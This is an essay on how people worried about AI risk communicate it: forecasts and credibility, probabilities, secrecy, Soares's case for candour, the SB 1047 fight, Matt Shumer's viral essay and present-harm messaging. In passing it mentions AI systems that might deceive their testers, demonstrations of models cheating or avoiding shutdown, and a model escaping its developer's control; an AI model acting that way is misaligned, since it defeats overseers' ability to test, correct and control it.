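In 2023, when the extinction statement and several others had put AI risk in the headlines, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, wrote to his colleagues that he was uneasy because the campaign might have succeeded too early. He guessed that AI capable of such a catastrophe was 15 to 40 years away, but the public was hearing a much more urgent message.

He asked them to picture 2028. AI has brought benefits and some ordinary harms, nobody has gone extinct, and the politicians who staked their reputations on the warnings look foolish. People remember AI risk the way many remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report whose warnings about scarce resources became a standard example of failed prediction. In this scenario the real danger is only beginning, but the people who could act on it have stopped listening. He didn't conclude that the campaigners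 should have kept quiet, but he wanted them to say openly that the date was unknown and quite likely more than ten years off. He also wanted them to avoid needless quarrels with researchers who study AI's present harms, since those researchers might appear to have been right.

The best reply came from a reader who argued that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so by 2033 few people would think of the warnings as a false alarm. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this plausible to likely. Another reader worried that a decade of impressive, useful and apparently harmless AI would make the warnings look silly.

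How much trust a quiet decade should cost depends on what the forecaster said. Suppose (the numbers are invented) a listener thinks it equally likely that a forecaster knows the subject or is an alarmist whose catastrophes never come. The forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe within ten years, and nothing happens. A forecaster who knew the subject would have seen that result 80% of the time, so the listener's trust should fall from 50% to

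0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%.

That is a small loss. If the forecaster had said 90%, the same calculation would give 9%. But a listener may remember "20%" as "they told us we were all going to die", and the forecaster would then lose as much credibility as if they had said 90%.

Two years remain until the end of 2028, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's scenario could still come true, but it looks less likely than it did because most forecasters have since moved their dates closer. A backlash did come, but it was caused by money and party politics, not by a missed date. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who thinks existential risk is low, told Pierson and Gibert on their podcast (*#18 David Thorstad*) that lobbying over extinction had set people against AI regulation in general. He cited a California safety bill that failed in 2024. He also thought that the effective altruism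 movement was behind the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman, and that the attempt had turned Silicon Valley against the movement because employees stood to lose valuable stock options.

The argument applies more strongly now than when he made it. The extinction statement of May 2023 contained no date, so an uneventful year could hardly refute it. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, and anyone can check that in thirteen months. People who repeat the forecast without its probability are taking the risk he described.

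A warning can also lose credibility over something other than its date. One reader of MIRI's 2024 update feared that if MIRI rested its whole case on alignment being very hard, and researchers then made progress, or seemed to, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other concerns. One response in MIRI's defense was that people should trust it less if it proved wrong. This is a good general reply to the fear of crying wolf, because someone who stays silent to protect their credibility is asking for trust they have never tested. The reply is weaker if the progress is only apparent, which the first reader also feared.

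### What people hear in a percentage

Researchers who say there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone usually mean that this is how worried they are after thinking about it. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that most people assume the researcher followed a known procedure to get the number, because that is how the probabilities they mainly meet, in rain forecasts, surgical odds and polls, are produced. Valentine compares this with a financial adviser who puts the chance of a client's portfolio going bust at 0.05% and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry, even if the guess was sincere.

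Valentine isn't happy with any of the alternatives. A researcher could explain that there are no good models, that colleagues disagree about the basic assumptions, and that 20% is what they would say if forced, but that explanation is rarely quoted in full. Saying "a small but serious chance" leaves out the estimate. Calling the risk far too high without giving a figure conveys hardly anything. Quoting the median answer from a survey of researchers is accurate, but it isn't the speaker's own view.

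The survey option has another problem. Thorstad points out that when most people think a risk is tiny, the few who don't will dominate the average. If nine people put the risk at one in 10,000 and one person puts it at 10%, the mean is about 1%, a hundred times the estimate the other nine gave. Valentine recommends using the median, which avoids this.

Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, has nearly the opposite complaint. He assumes the researchers are sincere and asks why they struggle to convince anyone that they are. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, in a tone Wennerberg compares to sharing "a fun little factoid". The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote a long, careful post in November putting the chance that misaligned AI would disrupt the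 reader's normal life within a year at maybe 20%, but Wennerberg thinks the qualifiers obscured the threat. He finds the protesters of Stop AI, some of whom have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, easier to believe because they behave as if they mean it.

He then describes how he would feel if he believed in a 10 to 50% chance of human extinction next year. Neither researcher had said that. Hubinger's figure covered ten years, and Shlegeris's included being enslaved, or being caught up in a war or bioweapon attack that AI had helped cause. He combined the two statements even though he had just quoted them both, so headline writers will do the same.

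It is hard to satisfy both complaints, because Valentine's most accurate option adds the qualifiers that make Wennerberg doubt the speaker. Researchers might manage it by stating the fear first, in ordinary words, then giving the number and admitting where it came from. This is a guess, since neither writer measured how listeners react. But both ask researchers to speak differently rather than stay silent, and silence would leave the public with whatever numbers are already circulating.

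### Which message, and to whom

In early 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* that it is risky to tell people only that AI will be enormously powerful, because many would conclude that they had better build it first. People who fear AI only as a weapon in the wrong hands may conclude the same. He preferred messages that would change how people respond. One was that misaligned AI would threaten everybody, so building it before a rival does is no protection. Another was that AI systems might deceive their testers, so good behaviour in testing proves little. He also wanted people to hear that the world isn't ready for powerful AI, and that companies should demonstrate that powerful systems are safe before releasing them.

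OpenAI's history supports his argument. Altman thanked Karnofsky, among others, for reading drafts of his 2015 posts on machine intelligence. Altman was fully convinced that AI was dangerous, but that message was evidently not enough by itself, because within months he was planning to build AI before Google did.

The weakness of Karnofsky's scheme is that speakers can't control what others repeat, and "AI will be enormously powerful" is shorter and more exciting than anything on his preferred list. By late 2026, though, the AI companies have spread that claim themselves, so holding back the rest of the message for fear of being misquoted no longer prevents much harm.

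The audience matters as well. In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Ruthenis (2025) argued that campaigners had already convinced nearly everyone they were going to convince among AI researchers, American policymakers and people who argue about AI online, and that further papers and demonstrations would have almost no value. Anyone who stopped reading there would mistake this for advice to give up, the bleakest case for saying less.

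Ruthenis wanted campaigners to say much more, to different people. He relied on a distinction between persuasion and framing from research on public opinion. Persuasion gives people new beliefs, and it works best on those who know little about a subject and have never heard the case before. Framing changes which aspect of a subject people put first, and it works better on those who know the subject well. The general public knew little about AI, and he thought most people pictured a chatbot that programmers had written line by line and fully understood. So he recommended reaching them through newspapers, comedians and podcasts with broad audiences, and suggested asking who would control a superintelligence if anyone could. He asked for restraint only on small protests. He feared that holding them before the public knew what they were about would make "those crazy fringe protestors" most people's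 first encounter with the idea, and spoil the first attempt at persuasion.

Ruthenis's readers disputed both halves of his argument, though the evidence on either side is anecdotal. One said that AI researchers revise their views all the time as new systems appear, and forecasters did change their dates after a single METR report this November. Ruthenis had also dismissed Washington on the grounds that Elon Musk and Vice President JD Vance had made up their minds, but Musk left the government within months, and Kokotajlo has since testified to a Senate subcommittee. On protests, members of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, answered that large movements nearly always start small. One member who had handed out leaflets reported that a quarter to a half of the people who stopped to talk were open to the idea of existential risk, and that most of the others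 were more interested in jobs, deepfakes or military uses. Other readers recalled big protests that had no small ones before them, and PauseAI's own protests in San Francisco had stayed at 25 to 40 people.

### Arguments that outsiders can't check

All of these reasons for restraint share a drawback. If people keep their arguments private, outsiders can't find the mistakes in them, and the public has to take the conclusion on trust.

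Thorstad describes a pattern that makes this worse. In what he calls "regression to the inscrutable", people who worry about existential risk grow most confident about the risks that are hardest to study. He thinks close study of asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war found that each was unlikely to cause human extinction. Concern then moved to engineered pandemics and AI, where there is much less to measure. He explains the error with a book of fifty sentences, the first 49 of which turn out to be true. You should suspect the fiftieth if you already know that one of the fifty is false, but without independent reason to think so, you should trust it more. In his view, nobody has independent evidence that extinction this century is likely, so each risk that proves small when studied should lower our estimate for those that remain.

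Ben Garfinkel, writing on a forum for effective altruists, noticed the same pattern and drew a different conclusion. Suppose you hear of a new danger and give it a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. If you could study it until the answer was clear, you would have a 90% chance of being reassured and a 10% chance of finding that the threat was real. You will therefore probably end up near zero for a danger you can study, but you stay at 10% for one you can't, because the estimate you would expect to reach by studying it is still 10% (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100%). So it is coherent to worry most about AI while expecting that a clearer view would probably reassure you.

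They disagree mainly about what probability to start from. Garfinkel says that some people seem to start near 50% and wait for evidence to lower it, while he starts low and wants an argument for raising it. Thorstad would start lower still, and would lower the figure again each time a related scare came to nothing. Nobody can settle this without seeing the arguments, and Thorstad complains that people won't always share them. When he pressed effective altruists for a detailed account of how a pandemic could kill everyone, they told him it was an information hazard, or knowledge that is dangerous to spread. He asked a very senior one why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no answer. The excuse has some merit in biology, since a detailed account of a lethal pandemic could serve as a plan for one, but a forecast that AI will automate research by 2028 is much less useful to someone trying to build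 that AI.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, criticised AI forecasts in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She described an unnamed organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret to avoid speeding up AGI development. A colleague replied that this was a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. Taylor thought that money and status pushed forecasts towards early dates. Her examples included the Human Brain Project, whose founder had promised a simulated human brain by 2019 and won large European Union grants, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s, which some American researchers had talked up as a threat to get money from their own government. She also said that a well-regarded person in the field had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments at all, in case people who thought them through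 built AGI sooner.

Her critics had good replies. She examined the forecasters but barely addressed the technical case, and a forecaster with a bad motive can still be right. One reader who later nominated the essay for an award admitted that it wasn't very rigorous and didn't support its thesis well. The word "scam" also goes further than her own text, which describes mostly self-deception and little conscious lying. MIRI, at least, expected its secrecy to make fundraising harder because donors would have less to judge it by, which is some evidence that it wasn't exaggerating to attract money. Events since 2019 have also favoured the forecasters she doubted.

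None of this addresses her complaint about secrecy, because outsiders in 2019 couldn't tell whether a private forecast was well-founded, or whether the reason for withholding was noble or commercial. When OpenAI launched, its founders talked publicly in an interview about making AI widespread and freely available. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quoted the interview and criticised the plan, and an acquaintance sent Musk that criticism a few weeks later. *OpenAI Email Archives* shows that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, answered privately that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

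A forecaster can withhold a technical method and still publish the reasoning behind a predicted date. The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute both do roughly this. Because the institute had published its account of what experts expect by 2030, a critic could find an error in it, and the institute corrected it.

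## The case for telling everyone plainly

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks people who fear AI should tell everyone, including politicians, exactly what they fear. In the summer of 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title sums up its argument. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) accused much of his own community of cowardice. He was criticising what they said, not their tone. People can be polite to a senator, and accept that the senator may disagree, while still naming what worries them most.

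### Voicing a smaller fear

Suppose an advocate is very worried about superintelligence but talks to an official about terrorists using AI to make a bioweapon, because she expects the official to find her real worry ridiculous. Soares thinks this is usually a bad mistake. The official is often quite willing to hear the real worry, in which case she has wasted the time she spent on bioweapons. The official may also leave thinking that bioweapons are the main problem. If she comes back a year later to say that everyone is going to die, the official will wonder why she didn't mention it before. Some people who would have agreed with her about superintelligence may oppose her over the smaller issue. Listeners can also often tell when someone's stated reason isn't the real one, which Soares calls "fishy".

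He suspects that advocates do this because they confuse "I would be uncomfortable saying this" with "this would go down badly". When they do mention extinction, they do it apologetically. Listeners notice the embarrassment and treat the idea as embarrassing, so the advocates conclude that they were right to avoid it.

In the discussion under his post, Soares called it courageous to tell someone that AI is their most likely cause of death, if you believe it, and cowardly to say that AI deserves attention because even a tiny chance of disaster matters, if you think the chance is large. He said an AI developer could also show courage by admitting that all the companies should ideally shut down, but that he is building the technology anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person.

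People with milder views can follow the same advice. One commenter, who doesn't believe the claim in the book's title, suggested saying with equal confidence that the threat is real and that society should do more about it.

Soares's best story is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger fear, that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years. The other guests told Soares afterwards that they were surprised. He says they have been blunter at later meetings he attended, to good effect.

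The dinner is a single example that Soares chose, and he says he isn't free to share all the details of such evenings. He also reports the objection that politicians say what they think their supporters want to hear. That may apply here, since the official presumably knew who was at the table.

He says more about the endorsement requests he and Yudkowsky sent out with their book, and is fairly open about how selective the results are.

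| Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|
| Very famous people, by cold email | Few replied |
| Media personalities | Many said they don't endorse books, though many of those offered an interview |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined, and some praised the book privately |
| National security professionals | Of about seven, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time |
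| People they could reach through a loose personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke | Almost all reacted favourably, and most endorsed the book |

Only the national security row has numbers, because the two men's own table of their attempts "quickly devolved into chaos". Most of the AI experts and lawmakers, the two groups that matter most here, declined. The more serious problem is that nobody sent the same readers a milder book. The endorsements show that a blunt message doesn't always put off distinguished people, but not that it works better than a cautious one, which is what Soares needs to show.

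Buck Shlegeris, the safety researcher whose November post Wennerberg found too heavily qualified, agreed in the comments that nobody should sound ashamed of a belief. But he thought it was a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't see it that way. The listener may wonder whether the speaker takes them for an idiot, and may find it harder to ask why anyone would believe the claim. Shlegeris tries to make clear which parts of his view are easier to accept, such as "AI is a huge deal", and which are harder, such as "the AI might want to take our stuff". Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty.

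They also disagreed about why advocates hedge. Soares blamed arguments among insiders over whether the risk is 25% or 90%. In his account, when an official asks how bad things look, the advocate answers with that uncertainty and forgets that both camps think the race to superintelligence is reckless. Shlegeris doubted that this happened often. He thought it mattered far more that so many people who worry about AI safety work for AI companies, which fits what Brundage and others have said about the drawbacks of speaking up.

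Another commenter, arguing from the 25% side, hedged on purpose because many ways of stopping AI could make things worse. The commenter compared people who confidently call for a stop to the Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's regime. This is a good reason to be careful about demanding a halt, but not to hide how bad one thinks the situation is. As someone replied, many people in this position would like AI development to stop if it could be done well, but tell outsiders only that stopping is naive.

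A former PauseAI worker supported Soares, having found that appeals to artists brought in almost nobody. Another reader wanted to go much further and shame AI company staff as evil. Others replied that people can do something evil without being evil, and that such an accusation is hard to take back. Soares's advice doesn't require such accusations, since people can say what they fear without judging everyone involved.

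### The fight over SB 1047

Soares's main example of timidity is SB 1047, a California bill written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

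Soares describes SB 1047 as a bill that "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports", which understates it. An earlier version also offered developers exemptions. *Thoughts on SB 1047* found that version reasonable on balance, and says a developer without an exemption could still go ahead, at extra cost, by arguing that its model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

Part of the bill's origin shows why speaking up can be worthwhile. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* describes a woman who hadn't realised that states had senators, but went to see one anyway and worked out her pitch in the car. A few months later, she heard that he had taken her words to heart. Her chance of making a difference must have been far better than the one in a million in the free-rider example.

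While his friends were drafting the bill, Soares advised them to say explicitly that AI threatened human extinction, and to design the rules to fit. After the veto, one of those friends decided that this advice had been completely wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who had said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and to JD Vance, who had said that it would protect the big AI companies from competition. Both men treated AI as an ordinary young industry. Soares thought the bill had encouraged this by asking only for paperwork, when people who really expected everyone to die would have asked for more.

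Soares admits that he and his friend each read the result as support for what they already believed. His reading also has weaknesses he doesn't mention. The remarks he quotes are about regulation in general, and neither Cruz nor Vance had a vote in the California legislature. People who followed the bill closely knew that fear of extinction was behind it. *Stop Losing on AI Liability* called its supporters a network "motivated by doomsday scenarios" and quoted the extinction statement by the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill. Another critic, in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, complained that the bill would regulate on the basis of "almost entirely speculative risks". The bill was therefore attacked over extinction even though its text didn't mention it. But these critics understood the fear and still opposed the bill, so mentioning extinction in the text wouldn't have won them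 over.

Shlegeris asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it certainly wouldn't have, and he thought they had probably persuaded Newsom. A tougher bill would have been easier to attack, and fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* similarly described most of the public and hundreds of leading scientists as supporting the bill, and people with money at stake as opposing it. If that is right, public misunderstanding wasn't the reason the bill failed, and plainer language would have done little to save it.

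Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, aimed directly at superintelligence, rather than SB 1047 with more restrictions. He recalled telling friends that such a bill would be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he acknowledged that this might be hindsight. He also thought SB 1047 had done some harm by giving the impression that annual safety reports were a reasonable response to the danger. Shlegeris thought the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, even though it fell well short of what he wanted.

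Newsom's own explanation doesn't help either side much. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a weaker bill by Wiener, SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. That is decent evidence for the friend who wanted to weaken the bill. But SB 53 does name catastrophic risk, including the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, so it was still fairly open about the danger.

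They also disagreed about why officials in Washington had, as both thought, become more open to talk of extreme risk. Shlegeris attributed the change almost entirely to AI getting better. Soares gave more credit to blunt advocates and to demonstrations of AI systems cheating or avoiding shutdown. He said that congressional staff had received him surprisingly well from the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place before OpenAI's o3 model and the rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek impressed Washington.

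His dates don't prove much, because those staff had already seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 by the summer of 2023. The demonstrations needed both a capable model and someone willing to explain it, so it is hard to separate the effect of better models from the effect of candour. An advocacy group with a hundred congressional meetings planned could learn something by tossing a coin to decide whether to open each one with extinction or bioweapons, then recording what each office did next.

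### How one speaker can release others

At Soares's dinner, the guests grew bolder after hearing someone else speak freely. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the model that Kuran later applied to 1989. In it, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be doing something before that person joins in.

Suppose ten AI researchers all privately expect an upheaval, but each will say so publicly only after a certain number of the others have. This threshold is 0 for the first researcher, 1 for the second, and so on up to 9 for the tenth. The first speaks out, which prompts the second, then the third, until all ten have spoken. If the second researcher's threshold were 2 instead, only the first would speak, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people. The average threshold would rise only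 from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of speakers would fall from ten to one.

If either of the two researchers in the second group with a threshold of 2 spoke slightly before they felt ready, the remaining eight would follow, even though an outsider would probably conclude that the group was full of sceptics. This complicates the free-rider calculation, because a few people are much more likely than the rest to change the outcome, and they can't tell who they are. In a group of one person with a threshold of 0 and nine with a threshold of 5, one more person speaking early would not lead anyone else to speak.

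The model assumes that everyone can see how many people have spoken, that each speaker counts equally, that thresholds stay fixed, and that nobody who has spoken goes quiet again. All of these are doubtful for AI. A Nobel laureate probably counts for more than ten junior engineers. If an employer punishes the first speaker, the others' thresholds will rise. An off-putting speaker could have the same effect, which is roughly what Ruthenis feared from small protests. The model also assumes that people already hold the view and are hiding it. That might be true of the members of Congress who praised Soares's book privately but wouldn't endorse it, though it doesn't fit members of the public who have never thought about superintelligence.

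Organisers can get around the fear of going first by collecting names privately and publishing them together. The 2023 statement on AI extinction risk appeared with several hundred signatures, so nobody had to sign alone.

AI companies have a related problem, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed support. Altman and Musk had both been warning about AI since at least 2015, so they hardly needed Amodei to speak first, though his essay may have made it easier for them. Supporting an essay is also a much smaller commitment than slowing down.

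### Matt Shumer writes to his parents

Soares was mostly addressing people who talk to politicians, while Matt Shumer wrote for everyone else. In "Something Big Is Happening", an essay he posted on X on 10 February 2026, Shumer told office workers that AI was about to do to their jobs what it had already done to his.

Shumer explained why he wrote the essay in an interview with *New York* magazine's Intelligencer, partly reproduced in QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026). He was 26, at home with his parents for the Super Bowl weekend, and unable to explain to them what he had just seen a new OpenAI coding model do. He said the good writing on the subject was "for nerds by nerds", and he wanted something his parents could understand. He used AI to help write the essay, giving it articles he admired and having it interview him for over an hour. In *Something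 big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) wrote that he had been giving friends and family a polite version because the honest one made him sound mad, which is a very good example of Soares's point.

Shumer's comparison with February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd, is effective because everybody knows a pandemic followed. Its weakness is that it relies on a warning that proved right, when most warnings that seem overblown at first are overblown. A reader who thought of the bird flu scare of 2005 instead would draw the opposite lesson.

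His main evidence came from his own work. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and return to a finished product, which the AI had tested by clicking through it like a user. He also cited the managing partner of a large law firm, who spent hours a day using AI and expected it to do most of his work before long, Amodei's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years, and a $1 trillion fall in the value of software companies. The fall in share prices shows that investors were frightened, but it doesn't show that their fear was justified.

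Shumer extended his argument from programming to everyone else's job by assuming that other fields lag behind coding by about a year. He told the interviewer that a model might be at "level 50" in coding and level 20 in law, and the next one might reach 100 and 50. Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, thought this assumption was the weak point. A coding model can improve by trial and error because a computer can check whether a program runs and passes its tests, but "there are no compilers for law". Kahn still took the technology seriously, and had written a book predicting that AI would transform office work by 2029.

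Kahn's supporting figures are weaker. In an OpenAI test of AI on professional tasks, human experts agreed with one another about the quality of the work 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. He suggested that automated checks might therefore be wrong a third of the time. But the experts disagreed with one another 29% of the time, and that doesn't mean they were wrong that often. The small gap between the two rates suggests that professional work is hard for both people and software to grade.

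Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype". He complained that Shumer had no data showing that AI could write complex apps without mistakes, and that Shumer had cited METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete but hadn't mentioned that it requires only a 50% success rate and covers only coding. He also recalled that Shumer had once promoted a model of his own whose results others could not reproduce. AI has improved considerably at long software tasks since February, which somewhat weakens the complaint about coding, but has less effect on the complaint about extending the result to law or accounting. Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important*, likewise thought the panic lacked evidence.

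Shumer also had a commercial interest in AI, since he runs a company that makes AI writing tools. He told readers to pay $20 a month for an AI subscription and to follow him on X to find out which model was best. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* describes the suspicion that the essay was an advertisement. He recommended ChatGPT and Claude, which other companies make, so the essay was not an obvious advertisement for his own product, but it could still have drawn attention to him and his industry.

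The best-known published attack objected more to his tone than to his forecast. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, agreed that AI was transformative but called the essay irresponsible. Neil Chilson runs AI policy at the Abundance Institute, where Kevin Frazier, who works on AI law at the University of Texas, is a senior fellow. They argued that opening with a deadly pandemic frightens people, which makes them miss opportunities and puts pressure on legislators to restrict AI. They wanted to celebrate what people can do with AI, such as the father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's fatal illness and get him treatment.

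They also accused Shumer of contradicting himself by writing that a few hundred people were shaping the future and then describing how anyone could now build an app. These claims are compatible, because a few hundred people can decide what AI will be able to do while millions decide what to use it for. Their worry about frightened legislators won't persuade a reader who thinks AI needs more regulation. They and Shumer also both wanted people to start using AI, and he told readers to practise for an hour a day.

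Neither side mentioned that this advice works for Shumer's parents and a few of their friends but can't work for everyone who saw the post. Shumer promised his readers an advantage from being early, and admitted that it would disappear "once everyone figures it out". In the version Fortune published, he told the public that a huge change was coming but asked for no law or public programme, leaving each reader to get ahead of the others.

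Nobody knows how many people read the essay. Kahn reported more than 55 million views, Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay* gave over 60 million, the Intelligencer interview 73 million and Olson more than 80 million. The caption on Kahn's article reported the views as "more than 50 million people", but X counts a view every time a post appears on someone's screen, even if that person has seen it before or scrolls straight past. The essay was about 5,000 words long and took some twenty minutes to read. If one view in fifty led to a full reading (an invented figure), 80 million views would mean 1.6 million readings, which is still a very large number for an essay about AI.

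Kahn quotes a sentence from the original that is missing from the Fortune version. Shumer had written that AI developers expected the change to reach other professions in one to five years, and that some said less. He then added that he thought "less" was more likely. In Fortune, he wrote only that he saw "more disruption, and soon". Fortune says it adapted the piece for brevity, but the cut also removed the easiest claim to check, which readers of the original can test in February 2027.

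### Consent and preparation

Shumer had another reason for speaking, which holds even if the upheaval probably won't come. According to Briefly, he said that even at a 20% chance, people "deserve to know and have time to prepare". Shumer's father, a lawyer a few years from retirement, hopes to retire before AI changes his profession. He can only judge whether that plan is sensible if somebody tells him what might happen.

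How much a person should prepare depends on the probability. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that preparing would save a worker $30,000 of hardship if AI took her job. If the chance of that is 20%, preparing is worth up to 0.2 × $30,000 = $6,000 to her. Building up some savings, as Shumer recommends, costs much less than that because she keeps the money, but abandoning a law degree halfway costs far more. She needs the probability to judge which preparations are worth their cost, and an essay that says only that nothing done on a computer is safe doesn't give her one.

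Silence is also unfair because people inside the industry are already preparing. The young workers Sun describes, who wanted jobs at AI companies to escape a "permanent underclass", were acting on a forecast that most people had never heard anyone argue for. If insiders use that forecast to buy shares and choose careers but don't tell outsiders about it, they gain at the outsiders' expense.

The argument from consent concerns the power of a small number of companies, which are trying to build something that many of their own staff expect to change everyone's life. The people affected can't agree to it or refuse it if they don't know about it. Doctors follow a similar rule when they tell patients about serious risks, even unlikely ones. The comparison isn't exact, because a patient can refuse an operation but no individual can refuse transformative AI. Voters can act only through their governments,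 and most governments have little control over American or Chinese companies. Telling people is therefore necessary for their consent but not sufficient.

This argument also counts against voicing a smaller fear in place of the real one. An official who supports a bill because of bioweapons, when its drafters wrote it because of superintelligence, hasn't agreed to what the drafters had in mind. Immanuel Kant proposed a test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795): an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only by keeping its principle secret. An advocate who cares about both dangers and mentions the more familiar one first would pass this test, but one who would be embarrassed if the official discovered her real reason would fail it.

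People with undramatic forecasts also have a duty to be open. The public is as entitled to hear from the economists who expect fairly ordinary growth as from Soares. Anyone who presents one view as the settled opinion of experts is also withholding information. Soares comes close to this when he suggests asking doubters what they know that the Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. That is a fair reply to someone who calls the whole subject a fringe concern, but it relies on deference and gives the doubter no reason that she could weigh for herself.

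## The case for starting with present harms

Some campaigners fear superintelligence as much as Soares does but would not open with it. John Sherman runs a nonprofit that warns ordinary people about extinction. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he says advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination", by which he means starting with things people already worry about, such as their children or the data centre going up nearby. Soares might call this evasive, but Sherman says the people who refuse to do it are stuck.

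*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case with data. Its authors work for three advocacy and campaign organisations, the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State. The paper argues that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have produced no mass movement. In a June 2025 Seismic poll of about 10,000 people in five countries, 60% were worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. But respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change and unemployment among the world's problems. The paper concludes that campaigners should reach people through problems they already care about, then push for rules broad enough to cover catastrophes too.

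### Three barriers

Advocates of starting with present harms think extinction messages fail partly because people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, a reminder of death makes people anxious, and they respond by holding on to their existing beliefs and dismissing the message. If so, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention and then lose it.

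People also underestimate exponential growth, even if they are highly educated and know about the bias. Something that doubles every four months will be 512 times as large after three years. Someone who sees it go from 1 to 2 in the first four months and assumes it will keep growing by 1 every four months will expect it to reach 10. *AI 2027* describes AI that speeds up its own development, so it seems unrealistic to readers who expect linear growth.

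The last barrier is that nobody has lived through an AI takeover. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. A parent can easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot, but has trouble imagining a swarm of nanomachines. Films like *The Terminator* depict a takeover, but Trippenbach and colleagues think these films also make it look like fiction.

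They admit that they inferred this from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. The self-reference effect is a finding about memory, and remembering a message is very different from signing a petition. A reader can also understand doubling and still doubt that it will continue. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for them because it did affect the public. They reply that many viewers remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That defends the self-reference argument, but it doesn't explain why a film about mass death failed to put people off.

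A simpler explanation is that people hear the warning, often accept it, and care more about something else. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a study by Rethink Priorities, 59% of the public agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, while 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A psychologist could also interpret these answers as avoidance, so polls alone can't settle which explanation is right.

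It is also unclear whether the warnings are persuading fewer people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, cites Seismic for a fall in concern about losing control of AI from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, describe that concern as steady at around 60%. Differences in the questions may explain the discrepancy, but the reported fall is not a sound basis for a strategy until someone has checked it.

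### A contest between eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote eighteen messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, and saw each message about three times on average.

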